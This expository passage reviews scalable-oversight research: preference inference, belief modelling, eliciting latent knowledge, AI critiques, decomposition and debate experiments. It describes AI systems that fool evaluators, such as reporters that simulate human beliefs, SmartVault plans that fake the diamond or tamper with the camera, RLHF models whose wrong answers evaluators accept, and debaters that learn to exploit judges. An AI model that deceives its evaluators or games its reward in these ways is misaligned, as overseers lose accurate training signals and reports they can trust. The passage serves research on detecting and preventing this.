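Suppose many evaluators compare two bus reports, A and B, and 70% of them choose A. Report A may be better, or report B may be better but A reads so well that 70% of the evaluators wrongly prefer it. The developer has only the verdicts, which are the same in both cases, and so cannot tell from them which report is better.

If n evaluators judge independently, the probability that exactly k of them choose A is the same in both worlds:

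P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(n − k)

Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses can't favour either of them. A developer who initially thought A had an 80% chance of being better should still think so after a million verdicts that are equally probable either way. The verdicts do measure the share of evaluators who prefer A, to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

A better training method can't help if it uses only the verdicts, because it behaves the same way in both worlds. If it picks A with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first world and q in the second, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

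Collecting verdicts on many pairs of reports doesn't necessarily reveal the errors either. If evaluators are right 75% of the time on ordinary comparisons and 25% of the time on misleading ones, they will split about three to one on every comparison. A developer who assumes that the majority is always right will overestimate the evaluators' accuracy and won't see which comparisons the majority got wrong.

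Other signs might help tell whether the labels are wrong. Perhaps people who have been fooled decide faster, or specialists disagree with everyone else. But the developer would need to know what each sign means, for example whether hesitation indicates a mistake or just a close call. Finding that out requires comparing some labels with known answers.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses a similar pair of worlds and calculates how many verdicts are needed to tell them apart. But as the paper defines them, both worlds seem to produce the same verdicts with the same probabilities, so the calculation doesn't show that more verdicts would be enough to distinguish them.

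### Separating goals from mistakes

The same problem affects everything a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, so that watching for longer would add nothing. The observer tries to explain this behaviour, π, with two things. A reward function R captures what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if

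p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes this true. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore R and always produce π. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal. For an evaluator who usually picks accurate reports but misses wrong battery prices, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

| What the evaluator wants | How the evaluator chooses |
|---|---|
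| Accurate reports | Sensibly, but overlooks wrong battery prices |
| Inaccurate reports | Reverses this goal, then chooses as in the first row |
| To make exactly these choices | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly these choices | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

Most of these explanations look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out as needlessly complicated, as scientists often do with absurd explanations. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the evaluator's choices has a million bits. No explanation can be much shorter, because anyone who has p and R can compute the choices from them. The last three explanations in the table need only those choices and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum length. The second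 explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs.

This assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. People's judgements about this vary between cultures, and one person's can change with how the question is worded, so the behaviour doesn't seem to determine the answer.

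An AI system that guesses the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. If we assume nothing about the planner, then for any way the system acts, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

People still work out one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. A developer can build in such assumptions too, and some are easy to accept, such as that evaluators don't secretly want inaccurate reports. Choosing between two sensible explanations is much harder. An evaluator who prefers a clear report with a wrong battery price may have missed the error, or may have seen it and cared more about clarity.

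The developer could point out the wrong price and ask people about their choice. Their answer is also behaviour, so it helps only if one assumes that it is a better guide to their goals than their first choice. Most people would accept that assumption, but somebody has to know the price is wrong before they can ask.

### What a model of evaluators' beliefs adds

If the developer knows what evaluators believed about an output, their verdict becomes more informative. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each output by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability. Let λᵢ(x) be how strongly output x really has feature i, εᵢ(x) how strongly the evaluator believes it does, and Rᵢ how much the evaluator values that feature. The output's true value and the evaluator's score are then

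true value = Σ λᵢ(x) · Rᵢ

score = Σ εᵢ(x) · Rᵢ

The evaluator's values are the same in both sums, but the score depends on beliefs instead of facts. A developer who knows the features and the beliefs can work out the values from the scores, then use those values to calculate what each output is really worth.

In a simplified version of the coding example, only validity and vulnerabilities matter. An evaluator scores a piece of code at 3, believing it to be valid and safe, although it has a vulnerability. This score shows that validity is worth 3 but gives no information about how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, so the developer could just as well conclude that the evaluator likes them. The evaluator then notices a vulnerability in a second piece of valid code and scores it at −7. A vulnerability must therefore be worth −10, and the developer can correct the first score from 3 to −7,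 even though the evaluator never noticed the vulnerability in that code.

In general, ambiguity remains if some change to the evaluator's values would leave every score the same but alter the true value of some output. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible output are a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believed they saw in the outputs they judged. Evaluators can therefore miss some flaws, as long as they sometimes notice each kind. Prior knowledge about the evaluators' values can fill some gaps. In another example, the developer knows that a child's liking for scary stories is exactly as strong as the child's dislike of moral lessons, so it doesn't need to measure both.

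Belief modelling corrects verdicts without making evaluators better at judging, but it needs a lot of information. To correct the first score, the developer had to know that the code had a vulnerability and that the evaluator had missed it. The method can therefore estimate how much evaluators would mind a hidden flaw, but the developer has to find the flaw some other way.

Lang and Forré suggest that a very capable AI model could supply the missing facts. A model represents the output it reads as a long list of internal numbers, and studies have found that many human concepts correspond to simple combinations of these numbers. The numbers could serve as the features. The developer could represent the evaluator's beliefs by showing the model only what the evaluator saw, instructing it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. The developer would fit the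 reward to the evaluators' scores using this restricted model, then apply that reward using the full model.

This proposal was untested when they published it, and they call imitating evaluators' beliefs its most speculative part. A model told to think like an evaluator might write what an evaluator would write while its internal numbers still reflect the vulnerability. The theory also assumes that people's values are simple weighted sums and that people can state scores directly, whereas in RLHF they usually only choose between two outputs.

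### Asking an AI system what it knows

If an AI model represents a fact that its evaluators missed, asking the model would be simpler. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report the facts it represents, even when its evaluators can't check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates sensors and machinery to protect a diamond.

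For each of many plans, the system predicts what a camera in the vault will show. People watch the predicted videos and judge which plans look good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the resulting video would look fine. To predict that video accurately, the system must in some way take account of the fake or the tampering, so its computations contain information that people can't see in the video.

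The developer adds a component called a reporter, which reads those computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train the reporter, people answer these questions for plans simple enough that they are sure what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly for plans they can't follow.

At least two reporters would do perfectly in this training. One looks up what the system has worked out about the diamond and translates it into words. The other works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. When a plan swaps in a convincing fake, the first reporter answers no and the second answers yes. If the developer used the second reporter to choose plans, the system would again favour plans that fool people.

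Christiano and colleagues call the second reporter a human simulator. The broader term is evaluation simulator, because the reporter could also imitate another AI system or an automatic check.

### Two theorems about evaluation simulators

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this story in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, a model learns from a human engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Its reward is 1 when its answer matches the engineer's label and 0 otherwise. They call an answer honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of being true.

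The first theorem states that if engineers make learnable mistakes during training, every model that is optimal on the training data is an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model can see, the engineer's most likely answer differs from the most likely truth. Suppose 90% of the programs that use a certain unusual function are faulty, but engineers label 80% of these programs as correct. The model earns a reward 20% of the time for calling such a program faulty, and 80% of the time for calling it correct. Any model that earns the highest possible reward will therefore call it correct, even though the model's best guess is that it is faulty.

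Random errors don't have this effect. If engineers mislabel 20% of all programs at random, a program with a 90% chance of being faulty is labeled "faulty" 74% of the time, so honesty still earns the most reward on average. Even a shared error may be too small to matter. If engineers miss 40% of the faults in programs with the unusual function, but never call a correct program faulty, one with a 90% chance of being faulty is still labeled "faulty" 54% of the time. The theorem applies only where mistakes are common enough to change which label is most likely.

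Wen and colleagues found that after a model was trained with RLHF, human evaluators accepted most of its wrong answers about long passages. A model that could recognise those answers as wrong would still have received more reward for giving them.

The theorem describes where training pushes a model, but real training rarely finds the best possible policy, so the model may not end up there. The theorem also assumes that the model's answers affect only its reward.

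The second theorem covers training only on programs that engineers can judge reliably. Suppose all 10,000 training labels are correct, but the engineer would misjudge some subtler programs that aren't in the training data. A model that predicts whether code is correct and one that predicts what the engineer would answer both earn the full 10,000 points. They differ only on the subtle programs, where neither has been scored. If nothing else in the training method favors one model over the other, it may produce either.

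The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty under those conditions, but an honest model remains possible, and the theorem doesn't show that evaluation simulators are likely. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent if, for all its developers know, it could produce either model. With that definition, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The theorem is useful because it shows that, to get a guarantee, a developer would have to include training cases where evaluators normally fail, use a training method that favours honest models, or make the feedback depend on more than the model's answers.

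### Harder training cases

People can create harder cases. In the SmartVault, a trusted operator could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result. Christiano and colleagues imagine camera software with a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator's label is correct, but a reporter that simulates the observer gets it wrong and loses reward.

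A better simulator would pass this test. It could imitate an ideal observer who checks all hundred weaknesses, rather than a typical one. It would then fail only when the system uses knowledge that no person has, such as how an unfamiliar physical effect can corrupt the camera's memory. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the operator AI assistants that teach people new science, but argue that training a system to predict well may take much less computation than training assistants to explain everything that system has learned.

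These are deliberately worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. A developer with a less demanding standard could still gain a lot from such training data. A simulator misses every fault that the engineer it simulates would miss, so simulating the best-informed engineer instead of a typical one leaves far fewer faults undetected. But if the system later finds faults that even the best-informed engineer can't recognise, the developer has no correct labels for them.

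### Training that favours honest models

Real training methods probably tend to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This inductive bias could favour either honest models or simulators. Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would make honest reporters more likely, and then for situations in which each penalty would fail.

Penalizing complexity might not rule out a simulator, because it could be simpler than an honest reporter when the AI system is large enough. A simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while an honest reporter only needs to know which of the system's internal quantities correspond to human concepts. But the model of human reasoning stays the same size as the system grows, and the translation into human concepts can become more complicated. For instance, a system that tracks individual atoms has no single quantity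 that stands for "diamond".

A penalty for computation has a similar weakness but may be more useful. An honest reporter can reuse work the system has already done to make its prediction, whereas a simulator has to work through a person's reasoning anew for every question. The penalty therefore favours honesty if imitating human reasoning on the training questions takes a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone could design a set of questions that meets this condition.

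They also considered penalizing the reporter for waiting until late in the system's computation. A simulator seems to need the finished video to work out what people will believe, while an honest reporter can answer as soon as the system has worked out where the diamond is. The penalty fails if the system can settle what people will believe before it settles what is true. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and only later decides whether to steal it. A reporter can then predict that people will think the diamond is safe, and answer yes without waiting for the system to work out what the robber decides.

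Simplicity or speed might favour either kind of reporter, depending on the system and the questions. None of these arguments measures how real training behaves. Researchers can get direct evidence by training models on easy questions and testing them on hard ones that the researchers can already answer. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case. Friedl and colleagues offered no solution in 2026, and they set aside the problem that a system may not share its developers' concepts.

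### Feedback from a model's internals

Two models can give identical answers but compute them differently. The second theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so a developer who could see that a model was predicting the engineer instead of checking the code might be able to penalise the model for that. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but only as future work.

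Some evidence suggests this could work. Lang and Forré cite studies in which researchers could sometimes predict from a model's internal numbers whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. But these predictions may rely on something that usually accompanies truth, rather than on what the model represents as true.

Suppose a developer uses the 10,000 programs that the engineer labelled correctly to look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that distinguishes correct from faulty code. A pattern meaning "this code is correct" and one meaning "the engineer would approve this code" would match those labels equally well. To choose between them, the developer needs either programs with faults that the engineer misses but another source reveals, or a way to recognise the right pattern without labels.

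## Helping human evaluators with critiques, smaller questions and debate

If an AI system points out a security hole that an engineer missed, the engineer can often confirm it, and the developer gets a correct label for a program the engineer would have misjudged alone. People still give the verdicts, so this kind of help improves the training signal only if it corrects more wrong verdicts than it causes.

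### Critiques of a model's output

In the simplest procedure, one model writes an output, and a second model, the critic, lists the output's flaws and where they occur. An evaluator reads those passages, decides which criticisms are valid, and then judges the whole output.

Suppose an evaluator working alone finds 25% of the serious flaws in bus reports. A critic points out 60% of them, and the evaluator accepts nine in ten of these objections. If the evaluator still finds a quarter of the flaws the critic misses, the two together catch 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 64%. But critics also raise unfounded objections. If the critic raises one such objection to every sound report and the evaluator believes one in five, the evaluator rejects 20% of sound reports. The policy would then learn to avoid whatever attracts these objections, such as an unusual but correct method.

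*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts early experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in AI-written code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models write better critiques but produce outputs that are harder to criticise. Critiques can therefore keep up with stronger models only if the critics improve at least as fast as the flaws become harder to find.

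Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the critic built by McAleese and colleagues outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. People are still needed to catch the flaws that the critic misses.

Cotra suggested in 2021 that researchers test such aids using models that know more about a subject than ordinary people but less than experts, an arrangement called sandwiching. Bowman and colleagues tried this with question answering in 2022. Non-experts answer questions with the model's help, and the researchers compare their answers with those of experts. The non-experts are in the position that experts will be in once models know more than any human. The comparison misses mistakes that the experts share, as does any answer key that experts write.

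### Combining human and AI judgements

People and AI judges can also divide the work. Jain, Bridgers and their co-authors at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI judge searched the web and rated every sentence 50 times. Its final rating for each sentence was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating.

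The AI judge was correct on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual participants were correct 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was correct 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI judge's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using the human majority for those 280 sentences and the AI judge for the rest raises overall accuracy to 89.3%. This gain of about 30 sentences may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold based on how well it worked on these same sentences.

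They then gave participants different kinds of help from the AI judge. Search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When participants also saw the AI judge's explanation, rating and confidence, they relied on it too much. Evidence alone helped when the AI judge was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But as participants got more practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

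A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found that help can make people worse where their judgement matters most. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, with tasks that included spotting deception, unsafe actions by AI agents and factual errors. The plurality vote of three people working without help was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

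The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
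| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

With either kind of help, people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of deception and 16% on one about values. They didn't know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they weren't simply deferring to it. People given subtasks often had little left to do. On one set of questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

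A reward model trained on these aided verdicts would inherit more of the AI system's errors, even where average accuracy had improved. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish that the help caused the differences. They also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the results may not apply to easier tasks.

Shi and colleagues also tried to work out in advance whether to trust the people or the model, using measures such as the model's stated confidence. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help, the best selection rule was on average 0.3 points less accurate than whichever of the two was better on its own. Jain and colleagues were able to choose between people and model because their AI judge's low confidence reliably marked the sentences on which people did better. Confidence predicted this much less well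 on Shi and colleagues' broader tasks.

### Smaller questions

A developer can also ask people an easier question instead of advising them on a hard one. Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, works in rounds. A person splits a question, such as whether electric buses will cost less over fifteen years, into smaller ones, such as what replacement batteries will cost. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines their answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round the copies are more capable, so the person can ask them harder questions.

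After eight rounds, the model's answer represents a tree with 5⁸ = 390,625 small questions at the bottom, although no person has dealt with more than five at a time. The method depends on people splitting questions well and on the model learning each round's answers accurately, because errors carry over from each round to the next.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues described in 2018, uses AI assistants to help people judge outputs. A developer might first train an assistant to check whether a source supports a sentence, since people can evaluate that work without help. Evaluators then use this and similar assistants to judge whole bus reports, and their verdicts train a reward model for the system that writes the reports. Once that system is good enough, it can help evaluators judge a transport plan for an entire region. If an assistant at the bottom has learned to sound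 convincing when it is wrong, its errors affect the verdicts at every level above.

A developer can also leave the task whole and have evaluators grade every step of the answer, which researchers call process supervision. Evaluators who grade only the final cost of the buses may reward a report in which two mistakes cancel out. If they grade each step, they can penalise both mistakes, and the model learns where it went wrong. However, this requires many more judgements, and each step has to make sense to someone who may not have followed the rest.

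That last condition has already caused problems. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each evaluator saw only one step of an argument. The evaluators recognised some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even small error rates can cause this. If evaluators wrongly reject 2% of valid steps, an argument with 50 valid steps has only a 36% chance of being accepted.

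Zhang and colleagues work out when many small checks are better than a single large one. Each extra check makes a false claim more likely to be caught, but also makes a true one more likely to be rejected by mistake. In one of their examples, a person has to check the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) and can use quick randomised checks instead of repeating the whole multiplication. Suppose each check, done correctly, exposes a wrong product at least half the time, and the person does 99% of checks correctly. A wrong product then passes all five of five checks at most 3% of the time, and a correct one passes 95% of the time. If the person does only 90% of checks correctly, a wrong product passes up to 5% of the time and a correct one only 59%.

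Under assumptions about how demanding each job is, five such checks meet their error targets, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort doesn't. How demanding real people find these jobs wasn't measured.

Random checks work well in this example because a single wrong entry has a good chance of affecting each check, but most work isn't like that. In another of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. If only one of 1,000 requirements fails, the organiser must check 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Asking someone who knows where the conflict is would be much quicker.

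### Debate over an argument of a million steps

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue over an answer, an evaluator decides which one is right, and the training algorithm rewards the winner. The reward gives the second system a reason to point out a flaw in the first one's answer. The evaluator never has to follow the whole argument, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to something small enough to check.

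Suppose the case for electric buses rests on 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps, arranged as a binary tree with the conclusion that electric buses will cost less at the top. The report's author splits this conclusion into two claims that together imply it, such as one about the cost of buying the buses and one about the cost of running them. The critic must choose which claim to dispute. The author then splits that claim in two, the critic chooses again, and so on. Each choice halves the number of remaining steps, so after 20 choices only one is left, such as the battery price on a particular page of a supplier's list. The evaluator looks up the page. If the price is right, the author wins. Otherwise, the critic wins.

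If the conclusion is false and every split is valid, at least one half of each disputed claim must be false. A critic who knows which half is false can trace the error down to a single false step. If every step is true, the critic will end up at a true one whichever halves it chooses. The author could cheat by proposing two true claims that don't imply the one above, so the evaluator may have to check the 20 splits as well as the final step. At two minutes each, those 21 checks would take 42 minutes. Checking all 1,048,576 steps would take about 35,000 hours, or 17.5 working years.

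Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, describes which problems debate could help a judge settle. A single adviser can convince an efficient judge of any claim that has a short proof. But to prove that White can force a win within a certain number of moves in a game like chess, played on a much larger board, an adviser might have to list a reply to every possible defence, and the list could be too long for anyone to read. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to know the rules. With perfect players, an efficient judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

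This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge makes no mistakes. Mistakes can do more harm in a debate than in a random check. If evaluators wrongly reject one true step in 1,000, a random check of one step in a correct argument will hit such a step 0.1% of the time. But an argument with a million steps contains about a thousand of them, and a dishonest critic who knows the evaluators' weaknesses can steer the debate to one every time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites other work from 2026 showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and suggesting juries of varied judges as a remedy.

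### Flaws that neither debater can find

The million-step debate also depends on the critic knowing where the error is. In 2020, Barnes pointed out the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater can sometimes easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent can't refute with a reasonable amount of effort. The critic may be sure that the buses won't be cheaper, perhaps because it has made its own forecast, but have no idea which of a million steps is wrong. If it guesses at every split, it has about one chance in a million of reaching the error.

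The critic could say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a good argument, and an evaluator who sees only the debate can't tell the two cases apart.

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate to address this. The prover splits a claim into parts, as before. The estimator only has to assign each part a probability of being true, so it doesn't need to locate the error. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that part. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can't easily find a probability that is clearly wrong.

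The method requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts change the probability of the conclusion only slightly. A long chain of deductions fails this test. If each of a million independent steps has a 99.9999% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 37%. Raising each step's probability by less than one part in a million would make the conclusion almost certain, and no evaluator could judge a difference that small.

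*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. In its example, an AI system defends a modelling assumption in a social-science paper, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 relevant published papers are correct and support it. If the system claims that 66 do, but the assumption fails this test, then at most 49 papers are correct and support it, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one.

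Now suppose the author claims only 50 of the 99. A single false claim among them would change the outcome, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets the critic show that the argument is this sensitive, and if the critic does, the author loses. Authors therefore have to give arguments that still hold despite a few mistakes.

The number of attempts a critic needs to find a false claim depends on ρ, Li and colleagues' measure of how sensitive a split is to errors. For the claim about 66 papers, ρ is about 4. The critic can choose parts with probabilities that give it at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one, so after d levels of splitting it has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of ending at a false claim. With three levels and 99 parts per split, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at each level, each attempt has at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a false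 one, and 191 attempts would give at least a 95% chance.

The binary tree of the bus report doesn't benefit. Both halves of every split have to be true, so a critic who can't tell which half is false has a one-in-two chance of picking the right one at each level. That makes ρ = 2, and after 20 levels 2²⁰ is again about a million. Debate therefore works for long deductive arguments if the critic can find the error. Otherwise it works only for arguments with some redundancy.

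The new protocol has two advantages over prover–estimator debate. Its guarantee holds for each question, not just on average over many, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect the second property to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer queries if the only way to find out what people would say about a claim is to ask them. To do better, researchers would have to assume something about how human judgements relate to one another.

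All these theorems treat the human judgement of the final claim as correct by definition. They show how to reduce a large question to a small one, but they don't make the answer to the small one more reliable.

### Experiments with debate

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Consultancy is a reasonable stand-in for RLHF, where evaluators see only the output and whatever the model wrote to support it.

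The results of debate depend heavily on whether the judge can see the evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, and accuracy rose further when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weak AI judges supervise stronger models on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. The judges had the same information as the debaters, and debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judges answer the question directly. Part of debate's advantage over consultancy in the hidden-story experiments may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which wouldn't help an evaluator who already has the full bus report.

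Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak baseline for debate. In many experiments the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger model instead proposed an answer it considered right and argued for it. In the debate condition, a critic, another copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker AI judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers could check these decisions because they used 976 programming problems with test suites and 120 visual puzzles with fixed solutions. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

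| Debater | AI judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

The last two differences could easily be chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.

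Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. The rate of wrong approvals fell by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected hardly any more right answers. This is the more useful improvement for training, since approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement without checking who was right. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones were also the most capable.

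The judge did about as well after seeing only the critic's first statement, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique and almost none from the back-and-forth. But these arguments were short, and the theory of debate is about arguments too long for anyone to read.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on people. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single Opus adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. These participants' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

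The improvement is real but modest. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, and with about 100 in each, the margin of error is roughly ten points. The final accuracy of 57.6% is therefore hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. Participants who read debates also started out wrong more often than those with a single adviser, so they had more errors to correct. When participants answered a related question after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting worked best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

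Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate had more opportunities to mislead them than to correct them. They also couldn't run a test or compare a grid, as the judges of programs and puzzles could. For these reasons, the study doesn't contradict the gains in the three successful pairings, but it shows that adding a debate can make an AI judge worse.

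Future models may be much more capable than their judges. Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 with four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured the gap in ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. At a given gap, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the gap grew.

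These experiments mostly used debaters that hadn't been trained to win debates. Training could make debaters more honest, or better at exploiting the judge, and early results suggest that it can do both. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026. In one, by Wells and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developers wanted) than ordinary training with an AI judge. Li and colleagues mention a similar arrangement in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, where one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

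### Fuzzy sub-questions and shared assumptions

Irving, who helped invent debate, also co-authored one of the main critiques of it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that methods like debate and amplification assume one person can judge each small question clearly and correctly, an assumption that often fails in research.

Splitting up a fuzzy question can produce more fuzzy questions. The debate about the buses might end with a question about what battery price a certain page gives, but it might also end with one about how well a trial in a warm city predicts results in a cold one. Experts could disagree about that, or all be wrong about it. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a person has to decide how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals. If the person gets this wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment may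 be wrong too. Bowkis and colleagues still think it is useful to split up a question if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

Their other objection is about combining the answers. Suppose ten forecasts all find that electric buses will be cheaper, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million. But if all ten use the same projection of battery prices, and that projection has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. An evaluator could judge each forecast well and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

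Such connections can be hard to find. Studies may share data, methods or assumptions, and AI-written studies may come from copies of the same model. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of studies can depend on one another even if no two are correlated. Debate usually treats an argument as a chain of deductions, which doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty.

The protocol from Li and colleagues rejects arguments that depend on a single paper, but it doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose 40 of the 66 papers in their example rely on the same faulty dataset. The claim appears to have a comfortable majority, but without those papers only 26 would support it. Evaluators who can't recognise the fault will approve any of the 40 that the critic picks.

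One response is to rely on less evidence. An AI system could select the few most important studies for people to examine, but people would then have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Developers could score these by how well a separate AI system can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer connections to trace. However, new studies that allow accurate predictions of the original conclusions will also reproduce any error those conclusions share.

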